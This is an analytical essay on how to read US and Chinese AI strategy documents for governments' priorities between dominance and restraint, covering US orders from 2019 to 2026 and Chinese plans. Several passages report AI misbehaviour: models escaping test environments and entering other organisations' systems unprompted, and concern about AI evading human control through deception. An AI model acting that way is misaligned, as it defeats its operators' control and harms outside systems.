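Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is a statement or action that would bring a large loss to an insincere government. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that the loss has to fall on the insincere. An honest government may lose nothing, for example when it makes a public promise that it intends to keep.

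A treaty offer is stronger evidence that a government wants the treaty when the rival might well accept. The deadlock government in the worked example values a mutual race at 40 and mutual restraint at 30. Suppose it can earn goodwill worth 2 by proposing a treaty it does not want. If the rival accepts and the government has to honour the treaty, it loses 10. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of acceptance is below 20 per cent, so an offer to a rival that is sure to refuse reveals almost nothing about what the government wants.

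CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in 2023, using four types of signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). A government can tie its hands, for instance by publicly committing to test its models. It can incur sunk costs at the start by building test facilities, or recurring costs by submitting to continuing verification or accounting for the chips in its data centres. It can also take on costs it can recover later, for example by investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

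Several of these measures would suit a government that wanted only to win. Test facilities and interpretable models help improve weapons and products, so spending on them is weak evidence that a government would accept limits. Accounting for chips is stronger evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would want to hide some of them.

Sincere governments also have reasons not to send strong signals. Yoder notes that most ways of showing peaceful intentions, such as cutting forces, leave a country more exposed to its rival or to third parties. Public promises to a rival also bind leaders less than public threats in a crisis, because voters tend to punish leaders more for backing down from a threat than for breaking a promise to an adversary. A government that fails to reassure its rival may therefore have peaceful intentions but consider reassurance too dangerous.

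Even convincing evidence of how a government ranks AI outcomes describes, at best, its present leaders under present conditions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that good behaviour today, when other countries can still retaliate, may not predict behaviour after AI has removed that threat. Another is that new leaders may want different things, or the same leaders may change their minds once they could achieve dominance.

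### Observations that would separate the views

The first three views make different predictions about five situations.

| Situation | Advantage first | Restraint preferred but not trusted | Other goals first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government could propose limits that bind both sides | Proposes them if it expects a refusal or is behind | Proposes them and means it | Proposes them if they spare growth and control at home |
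| Limits would need costly inspections | Pays to watch its rival but resists inspection at home | Pays, and opens its own laboratories | Sees little reason to pay |
| The rival offers limits that inspectors can check | Refuses, or accepts and looks for gaps | Accepts | Decides by what the limits cover |
| The government could give up an advantage without return | Keeps it | May give up a small one to test the rival | Gives up advantages it doesn't value |
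| The rival stops or falls far behind | Presses on | Slows down | Carries on with its own plans |

A conditional offer to freeze AI development is stronger evidence when it comes from the country that is ahead. A government that is behind has good reason to propose a freeze, because a freeze would hold its rival back more.

A government's consent to inspections of its own laboratories is stronger evidence than its spending on ways to monitor a rival, because such spending is hard to tell apart from ordinary intelligence work. But even a sincere government may refuse inspections to protect military secrets.

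Good inspections also make rankings harder to tell apart. In the prisoner's dilemma row of the worked example, a government that keeps to a treaty gets 60. If it cheats, it gets 78 when nobody notices and 8.8 when inspectors catch it and the race resumes. Cheating has the higher expected value only if the chance of detection is below (78 − 60) / (78 − 8.8), or about 26 per cent. Above that, a government that ranks winning first keeps to the treaty as reliably as one that ranks restraint first. Observers therefore learn less from its compliance about what it wants, although its rival also has less need to know.

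The best evidence of deadlock is a government refusing limits that it understood and that could be checked. Even then, the refusal may be a bargaining tactic, or a government that puts growth first might reject a treaty over a single clause about factory software. It would help to know which part the government objected to and whether it made a counter-offer.

Governments rarely give something up for nothing, and what a concession shows about their priorities depends on whether they valued what they gave up. Selling advanced chips to China looks like a concession to someone who thinks chips will decide the AI race, but like an ordinary sale to a US official who wants the world to run on American technology. Restraint by the weaker side is also ambiguous. Yoder notes that by the early 2000s China had shown no significant wish to overturn the international order, but that even a hostile China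 would have behaved well then, to keep the United States from trying to contain its rise.

A one-sided concession can also test a rival's intentions. In a 1987 experiment, Plous compared a strategy of matching the other player's moves with one that began with unconditional cooperation. The opening concessions drew more cooperation when each player wrongly believed that the other wanted to win than in a true prisoner's dilemma. The participants were laboratory volunteers, not governments, but the result suggests that a rival's response to a small concession would be worth watching closely.

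The last row of the table is the clearest test in theory, because it describes the only situation in which players in a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt would behave differently. In practice, a frightened leader may not feel far enough ahead to slow down. Jervis describes the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union built one first. Both camps could have been equally keen on restraint. An observer also needs to know how safe a leader feels to interpret a decision to press on.

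Testing the fourth view, on which policy changes with the people in charge, requires a record that spans more than one administration.

### How each kind of evidence misleads

Politicians give speeches to several audiences at once. In his farewell address in January 2025, which Abiri quotes, Joe Biden warned that AI could "spawn new threats" without safeguards and also insisted that America, not China, must lead its development, so the speech can be cited as evidence of either preference. Yoder observes that governments trying to reassure a rival hide their conflicts of interest, while governments bargaining over something exaggerate them to win concessions. A remark is stronger evidence when it could hurt the speaker with the audience hearing it, as when a president tells voters that the country should give up a lead.

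Strategy documents are usually compromises among ministries that each want their own concerns included. A sentence about catastrophic risk may show only that one office asked for it and nobody objected. Omissions can be more revealing. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered what would happen if neither did. An AI strategy that discusses leading, lagging and competing, but never the possibility that both sides hold back, has the same gap.

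Budgets commit real money, but they may not show a government's motive, because the same data centre can serve hospitals, banks and an air force. Yoder makes a similar point about the South China Sea, where China might want natural resources, military power, control of shipping or a symbol of national identity, and each motive would mean something different to Washington. Some spending is also secret. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), formerly the US Department of Defense, orders faster work on special initiatives described in classified annexes. A published budget therefore gives a minimum for military AI spending and doesn't reliably show what the secret part is for.

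Negotiating positions are often opening bids. A government that would settle for a modest limit may first demand a sweeping one, or refuse to discuss limits at all, to get a better bargain. Its position after several rounds is better evidence of what it would accept than its first position.

Surveys seldom reach decision-makers, and the people they do reach may not be typical. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners found through professional networks, and warn that the sample may over-represent people who see AI as an important policy issue. The opinion polls and researchers' letters that Roussel and colleagues cite come from people even further from the decisions.

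### Whose preferences count

The rankings that matter most are those of the people who can make or block a decision, and these people differ from one decision to the next. An American president can slow a military programme by order, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and a later president may withdraw from it. Jervis argues that leaders in general cannot bind their successors.

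Departments and legislatures can disagree. Contract talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that within a few months members of Congress had introduced several bills to write Anthropic's restrictions into law. Neither the Pentagon's position nor the bills alone show what the United States as a whole wanted, and a bill that never passes shows only what its sponsors want.

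CSET warns that the motives of AI firms may differ from those of the country where they are based. Patell and Guest note that in the United States companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation to build very powerful AI, but foreign governments may not distinguish between the companies and the state. They cite research on Chinese military analysts' response to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go, which found that the analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing could therefore mistake a chief executive's ambitions for US policy. Those ambitions should count as the government's own only where officials fund them or give something up to protect them.

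### Chinese texts in translation and under censorship

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator's choice between them can turn a sentence about accidents into one about foreign threats. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" has often described equipment that foreign suppliers cannot cut off or tamper with, which concerns technological sovereignty. A reader who takes every "controllable" as a reference to loss of control will find far more concern about it than the authors expressed. The term *shikong*, "to go out of control", is a better sign of that concern, though the reader still has to check from the context that the author means an AI system and not a market or a crowd.

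Censorship makes silence hard to interpret. If no Chinese official publicly questions a policy, there may be no disagreement, or officials who disagree may say so only in internal papers. When a state newspaper prints a scientist's warning about uncontrollable AI, the authorities evidently tolerate the warning, but they may not agree with it. Party drafters also repeat set phrases from one document to the next, so a change to a phrase can be more informative than the phrase itself.

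### Three questions to ask of a strategy document

The first question is which goal has priority. It is better to look for the goal that the drafters use to justify the others, and for the one with deadlines and funding, than to rely on the order of a list, which is weak evidence.

The next piece of evidence is which risks the drafters name, and whether loss of control is among them. A document can list job losses, bias, crime and foreign attack even if its drafters have never considered that a system might escape its operators.

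The third question is which takes priority when the goal and a risk conflict. Drafters often avoid it by promising both safety and speed, but some answer it plainly. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, telling commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This clearly puts speed first, but it concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt AI and does not show whether Hegseth would accept a limit that also bound China.

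An invented passage shows how the questions work.

> Our nation will lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2035, to raise productivity and improve public services. We will prevent criminals and hostile states from misusing AI, and keep it safe and controllable. Safety rules must not delay the adoption of new systems.

Leadership comes first in the text and has a deadline, but the words "in order to" make it a means to growth. The only risk the drafters describe is misuse. "Controllable" might refer to loss of control, but nothing else in the passage supports that reading. When safety and speed conflict, speed takes priority. The passage fits the other-goals view best, but it fits the advantage-first view nearly as well, since a government that wanted to dominate its rivals might also prefer to talk about public services.

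Suppose the last sentence instead read: "We will halt the training of any system that its developers cannot reliably shut down, provided that other leading countries do the same." The drafters would then be naming loss of control as a risk, ranking it above speed, and making their restraint depend on their rivals', as the trust view predicts. This would still be only a stated preference, which the government could make more credible by inviting inspectors into its laboratories.

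## How US strategy documents ranked risk against dominance from 2019 to 2026

Two presidents and one commission produced the main American strategy documents on AI between 2019 and 2026. The documents can be compared by which goal comes first, which risks the drafters name, and what takes priority when the goal and the risks conflict. Donald Trump was president until January 2021 and again from January 2025, with Joe Biden in between, so the comparison also gives a rough test of whether these choices depend on who is president.

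### Keeping a lead, 2019 to 2021

The executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Trump signed in February 2019, describes continued leadership as "of paramount importance" to the country's economy and security. It also presents leadership as a way to shape the technology abroad to suit American values. The order addresses the risks that rivals would acquire American technology, that attackers would tamper with AI systems, and that Americans would lose trust in AI if it eroded their privacy and civil liberties. It does not mention AI escaping human control, which is unsurprising given how limited AI was at the time. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced three days later, could write a few plausible paragraphs.

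On the third question, agencies had to reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting privacy, civil liberties and national security, but they received no rule for choosing between these aims.

Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 15 technologists and former officials chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, warns that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026. They also named more dangers than Trump had, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, disinformation, engineered pathogens and military systems that accidentally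 escalate a crisis.

This document comes closest of any in the series to weighing a limit that would also bind rivals. The commissioners rejected a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons because nobody could yet verify compliance and because they expected Russia and China to violate it. But they wanted Washington to ask both countries to match its policy that only a human may order the use of nuclear weapons.

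Both recommendations are as consistent with a government that wants to win as with one that would accept limits if it could trust its rivals. Anyone who wants to keep a weapon can object that a ban is impossible to verify, and the nuclear pledge would not have required the United States to give up anything more than it already had. The report was also only advice, so it shows what an influential group wanted the government to do.

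### Biden's order and memorandum, 2023 and 2024

Biden issued his main order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. It opens with the technology's potential for "both promise and peril", and its first paragraph warns of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. The first of its eight principles is that AI must be safe and secure, and the second is that responsible innovation and competition will allow the United States to lead.

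The clause with the most legal force also concerned safety. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. No known model had then used that many. The companies had to describe the training, explain how they protected the finished model from theft, and hand over their safety test results.

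Most of the order is about what people might do with AI, but it also mentions loss of control in its definition of the models that worried its drafters most. These were models that could make it much easier to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The order made companies disclose some information but did not slow them down. It gave no one in government the power to stop a training run or a release, so a company could lawfully continue after reporting alarming test results.

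In October 2024, Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI. Its first objective is for the United States to "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which combines leadership and safety in one goal. The second is to use AI for national security, and the third is to build international rules. Biden warned that unless the government acted with "responsible speed", it risked losing ground to strategic competitors. He told agencies to attract foreign talent, speed up the construction of data centres and protect American laboratories from spies.

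The memorandum also contains the most thorough list of dangers in the series. It made the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing before release. The institute had to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with the same abilities. A companion framework banned some government uses of AI, including any that would remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

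The government accepted limits on its own agencies' use of AI while it worked hard to help American companies build more capable systems. The memorandum called for testing for loss of control, but it treated falling behind as the more urgent problem.

### The turn to dominance in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office. Three days later, in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, he told officials to find and undo whatever agencies had done under it. The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The only flaw in AI systems the order mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt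 to paralyze this industry".

"Dominance" is a stronger word than the "leadership" of 2019, since a country can lead while others stay close behind. It is less clear how much the change in wording matters, because both orders present a lead in AI as a means to prosperity and security, and Trump talks of dominance in many other fields. The omission of every safety risk is better evidence than the new word that priorities changed.

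Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In the passages that Abiri quotes, he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. He conceded that this did not mean dropping all concerns about safety, but he still put opportunity ahead of safety more bluntly than any other document or speech in the series. He was pressing European governments to loosen their rules on American companies, so he had reason to put the case strongly.

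The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with the race for global dominance. Most of its proposals remove obstacles, for example by steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. The plan also addresses risk, despite its reputation for ignoring it. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and recommends a research programme on how to interpret and control them. It calls for CAISI to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also proposes requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

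None of these measures slows developers down. The plan supports research on control on the grounds that poorly understood AI is hard to use where lives are at stake, especially in defence. By that argument, safety research helps a country win, so pursuing dominance does not conflict with reducing risk.

The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order Trump signed on the day the plan came out, seeks to secure "continued technological dominance" by getting the rest of the world to adopt American technology and standards. In November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, with an order that describes a "race for global technology dominance" (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). December's National Security Strategy lists among the country's vital interests that American technology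 and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". Among technological dangers, it focuses on theft by foreign competitors and dependence on their supplies.

The presidential documents do not show how widely senators opposed giving up state AI rules for speed. Abiri recounts that in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with almost every senator from the president's own party in favor of removal. In December, Trump issued an executive order on state laws to try to get some of what Congress had refused him.

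### What the June 2026 order does

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its main provision is a procedure that lets the government examine some frontier models early.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, leads the technical work. Officials build a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking, and choose the score above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the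 model early so that they can secure important systems before attackers have anything similar.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, an intermediate step, although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The public might therefore have to wait longer, but 30 days is a maximum, and a company could offer two days or none.

Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no power to block a release, whatever they find. Under one clause, the procedure cannot be read as authorizing any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models, "including frontier models". The remaining sections direct agencies to defend their own networks, set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and fix software flaws, and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

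### What prompted it, and whether the ranking moved

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Cameron reports that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft order on AI safety, which was partly inspired by Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too dangerous to release publicly.

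Cameron connects Mythos to the abandoned draft and not directly to the order Trump signed, but Mythos is the most likely cause of both. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives as a reason for the order that new cyber and national security considerations emerge as AI becomes more capable. The order's text also suggests alarm about hacking. It uses "cyber" and "cybersecurity" 17 times, six of them in the names of offices and agencies. It does not use the word "safety" or mention biological or chemical weapons.

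The 2026 procedure measures only cyber capability, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at deceiving its operators would not reach the threshold. Biden's 2024 testers, by contrast, had to look for autonomous misbehaviour. The choice of tester fits the focus on cyber capability. In 2024 a safety institute inside NIST led voluntary testing. In 2026 the NSA decides which models count, and NIST is one of several bodies it works with.

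The June order hardly differs from those of 2025 on the first and third questions. Trump opens it by attributing American leadership to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, and he presents cybersecurity as strengthening "our global AI dominance". According to the fact sheet, the administration's "one goal" is to rapidly deploy the best and safest technology to defeat any threat.

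Cameron is right that the government's position shifted, since it had wanted little to do with frontier models and now wanted to inspect them. But the order added a security check without changing the ranking, because inspection also suits a government that puts advantage first. Early access lets the government patch its own networks before rivals can attack them. The fact sheet also lists among Trump's earlier achievements a national cyber strategy that uses American capabilities "for both offensive and defensive missions", and an agency that spies on foreign computers has obvious reasons to want a month of exclusive access to the best hacking tool in the world.

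The clause against licensing makes it less likely that the government was worried about loss of control and began with hacking because the evidence there was clearest. That remains possible, but officials who expected to need stronger powers later would have had little reason to reject them in advance. The clause is little evidence of whether the government would accept limits that also bound China.

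### The framework nobody outside has seen

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary procedure. On 3 August an official told CBS News that the procedure was ready and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the official gave no details of the procedure, and the White House did not publish it.

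This leaves us without the evidence needed to answer the third question. When testers find something alarming in a model, the framework might require a delay or a fix, or it might leave everything to the developer. The hacking tests and the threshold are classified as well. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published test would help attackers and let companies train their models to score below the threshold. But it means that outsiders can judge the government's priorities only from the order, which doesn't require developers to wait for a satisfactory result before releasing a model.

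### "Super intelligence" and the September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), ordering federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump tried out the name at the United Nations General Assembly about a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

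The official term "super intelligence" is much broader than what researchers mean by "superintelligence". It covers everything federal law already defined as AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as a program that recommends films. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, got 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

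The order is therefore no evidence that the US government is trying to build superintelligence in the researchers' sense, or that it fears it. It also makes word counts an unreliable measure of official concern, because federal mentions of "super intelligence" jumped in the autumn of 2026 for reasons unrelated to what officials believe. The jump is also uneven, because agencies switched terms at different speeds. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some still writing "AI" in December. She also quotes Trump saying that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", but he was explaining why he liked the name and did not commit to any action.

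The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed the same day, has more substance. The text is one page long, and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia also signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

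Banks and other large companies control their finances in much the same way. The method is good at catching people who break a firm's own rules, but it depends on the rules being strict enough. The accord contains no standard for how dangerous a model may be before a company has to stop training it.

It does name a risk that was missing from the June order. Companies should watch for biological and chemical threats as well as cyber ones, and ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this language to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. In these cases nobody had told a model to attack the outside system. They were small examples of AI acting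 outside its operators' control, and within a few months the president had signed a text about preventing them.

However, the accord creates no new legal duties, though its text acknowledges that laws or regulations might follow. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them on the same occasion, a position he had also taken in Paris 19 months earlier. Less than a week before the accord, Kratsios had told the UN Security Council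 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

Dario Amodei, who called for pacing the frontier in the same month, was one of the signatories. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. If Trump had wanted to explore a slowdown, he could have discussed it with Amodei, who led a leading laboratory and favoured one. The accord sets no limit on capability, and Basu sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Still, a president who feared China might also have left out a limit, because a pact among American companies would not have bound China.

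### The documents side by side

| Document | First goal | Risks named | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, February 2019 | Leadership, for growth and security | Theft of technology, tampering, loss of public trust | Left open; agencies must cut barriers and protect rights |
| National Security Commission report, March 2021 | Staying ahead of China | Cyberattacks, disinformation, pathogens, accidental escalation | A ban on autonomous weapons |
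| Executive order, October 2023 | Safe and secure AI | Social harms, weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Some of the companies' secrecy |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Leading in safe AI | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous misbehaviour, falling behind | Some government uses of AI |
| Executive order, January 2025 | Global dominance | Ideological bias | Biden's safety policies |
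| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Opportunity and American leadership | Excessive regulation, authoritarian misuse | Safety rules |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Winning the race | Weapons, cyberattacks, poorly understood systems | Regulation, including state laws |
| National Security Strategy, December 2025 | American technology and standards worldwide | Theft, dependence on foreign supplies | Not addressed for AI |
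| Executive order, June 2026 | Innovation, security and dominance | Hacking | Compulsory licensing, which it rules out |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| "Super intelligence" order, September 2026 | A new name for AI | None in its main provisions | The old name |
| Industry accord, September 2026 | Self-regulation | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | Nothing that the law requires |

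### Was 2023–24 a real exception?

Much of this record supports the reading that American governments put leadership first throughout, and only their attention to risk varied. No document in the table proposes giving up a lead, and none discusses what the United States would do if China stopped. In October 2023, when safety was the first stated priority, Biden used his strongest legal power to collect information, not to limit the pace of development. He also wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". A year later, his administration treated leadership and safety as a single objective.

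The rival reading is that 2023 and 2024 differed in kind from the other years. Biden required companies to report, whereas Trump, facing much more capable models in June 2026, only asked companies to cooperate. Before any laboratory had reported the kind of incident that led to the September accord, Biden's officials were also describing systems that might evade human control. Trump's phrase about paralysing the industry suggests that he thought the difference was large, although a president has good reason to exaggerate the burden his predecessor imposed.

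The rival reading is correct that Biden's government was more willing than Trump's to impose safety requirements on American companies. That does not show that it ranked the four outcomes differently, because the reporting rule placed so little burden on companies that a government could have adopted it whether it preferred winning or mutual restraint.

The documents are more informative about which parts of American policy last. In January 2025 official concern about safety collapsed within days of a change of president, although the technology was the same, as we would expect if governments had no settled ranking. By June 2026 the technology had changed under the same president. Between January 2025 and September 2026 the dangers named in Trump's documents grew from ideological bias to weapons and cyberattacks, and then to models that break into computers without being instructed to, but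 leadership remained his first goal. It seems to be the settled part of his ranking, at least while he expects China to keep racing.

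## What Chinese leaders and party documents put first

American AI policy changed sharply when a new president took office. Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, before it had an AI strategy, so China's AI policy cannot be compared across leaders. But AI has become much more powerful since then, and official texts from different years can show whether that changed the leadership's priorities.

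Five texts matter most. In July 2017 China's State Council, or cabinet, issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which opens with the aim of building a "first-mover advantage". China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises the plan's deadlines for Chinese AI: keep pace with the world's best by 2020, make a major breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030. In July 2024 the party's leaders set out their economic and social policy at the Third Plenum, a meeting they hold about once every five years.

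In April 2025 Xi addressed a study session of the Politburo, the party's two dozen most senior officials. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In August 2025 the State Council released its AI Plus (AI+) policy, the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). In March 2026 the national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the whole economy until 2030. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is an English translation.

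| Text | First goal for AI | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| Development plan, July 2017 | A first-mover advantage, then world leadership | Lost jobs, loss of privacy, social instability |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Growth through new industries | Threats to public safety, without details |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | Self-reliance and practical use | "Unprecedented risks and challenges", without details |
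| AI Plus policy, August 2025 | Use of AI throughout the economy | Opaque models, false outputs, bias |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Growth and self-reliance | Deepfakes, data abuse, breaches of privacy |

None of the five states plainly which takes priority when a goal and a risk conflict. Chinese drafters prefer to promise both, and the Five-Year Plan lists "ensuring both development and security" as one of its core principles. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often invoke an old party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On that view, it is hard to argue for any safety measure that would slow growth much.

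### One word for safety and security

*Anquan* means both safety (protection from accidental harm, in CSET's definition) and security (protection from deliberate harm), so a translation can suggest a policy change that didn't happen. In 2018 the Politburo wanted AI to be *anquan, kekao, kekong*. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, translated the phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable", according to an editor's note in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2025 session. When Xi repeated the phrase at that session, CSET's translator chose "safety". Someone comparing the two English versions might conclude that Xi's concern had shifted from deliberate to accidental harm.

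In the Five-Year Plan, the word also applies to food supplies, energy, mines and the party's ideology. Sheehan thinks that for years senior leaders used the "controllable" phrase to mean national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems.

Context can narrow the meaning, and the Third Plenum decision is the best example. Its official English version includes a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, while the party's concerns about online content appear in a separate section. Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, which seems right. But the follow-up documents differed on which threats. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article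 in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, called for work on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", which is much closer to a concern about losing control of AI.

### Growth through use

The Five-Year Plan keeps "economic development as our central task". It cites weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and a changing population as reasons growth needs help, and AI is one of its main remedies. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute (DigiChina *Forum*, 2026).

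The State Council's targets have also shifted from comparing China with the rest of the world, as in 2017, to measuring how widely people use the technology, under the AI Plus policy. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) gives the new targets as a penetration rate for new intelligent devices and AI agents above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. A related policy for factories, translated by CSET, aims to bring three to five general-purpose large models into deep use in manufacturing.

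Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concludes in DigiChina's *Forum* that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly finds that the Five-Year Plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology and does not focus only on the frontier.

The emphasis on use may have another cause. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, points out in DigiChina's collection that state universities and institutes make a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that companies often fail to exploit them. Officials who want to correct this weakness will talk constantly about applications, whatever they think of the most advanced models. The texts are good evidence that Chinese leaders want AI in factories and hospitals, but weaker evidence that they care little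 about the most advanced models.

### Political control

The Five-Year Plan's chapter on national security puts political security "at the top of the agenda". It defines political security as the security of state power, the political system and ideology, and promises to crack down on subversion by hostile forces. This is the most explicit ranking in the five texts, but it compares political security only with other security tasks, not with growth.

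The rules for AI companies give a better idea of how much the party will give up for control. Between 2021 and 2023, regulators issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that the 2023 rules require companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which mainly aim to prevent politically sensitive content. An evaluation could therefore show that a chatbot avoids such content without showing whether it can deceive its operators.

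Arcesati and Creemers (2024), in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, add that companies found the obligations cumbersome and that regulators were turning them into detailed technical standards. Creemers writes that managing risk is "a first priority" where AI threatens the integrity of the regime, and that Chinese firms must accept this as a condition of doing business. This priority is a revealed preference, because the government slowed an industry it wanted to grow.

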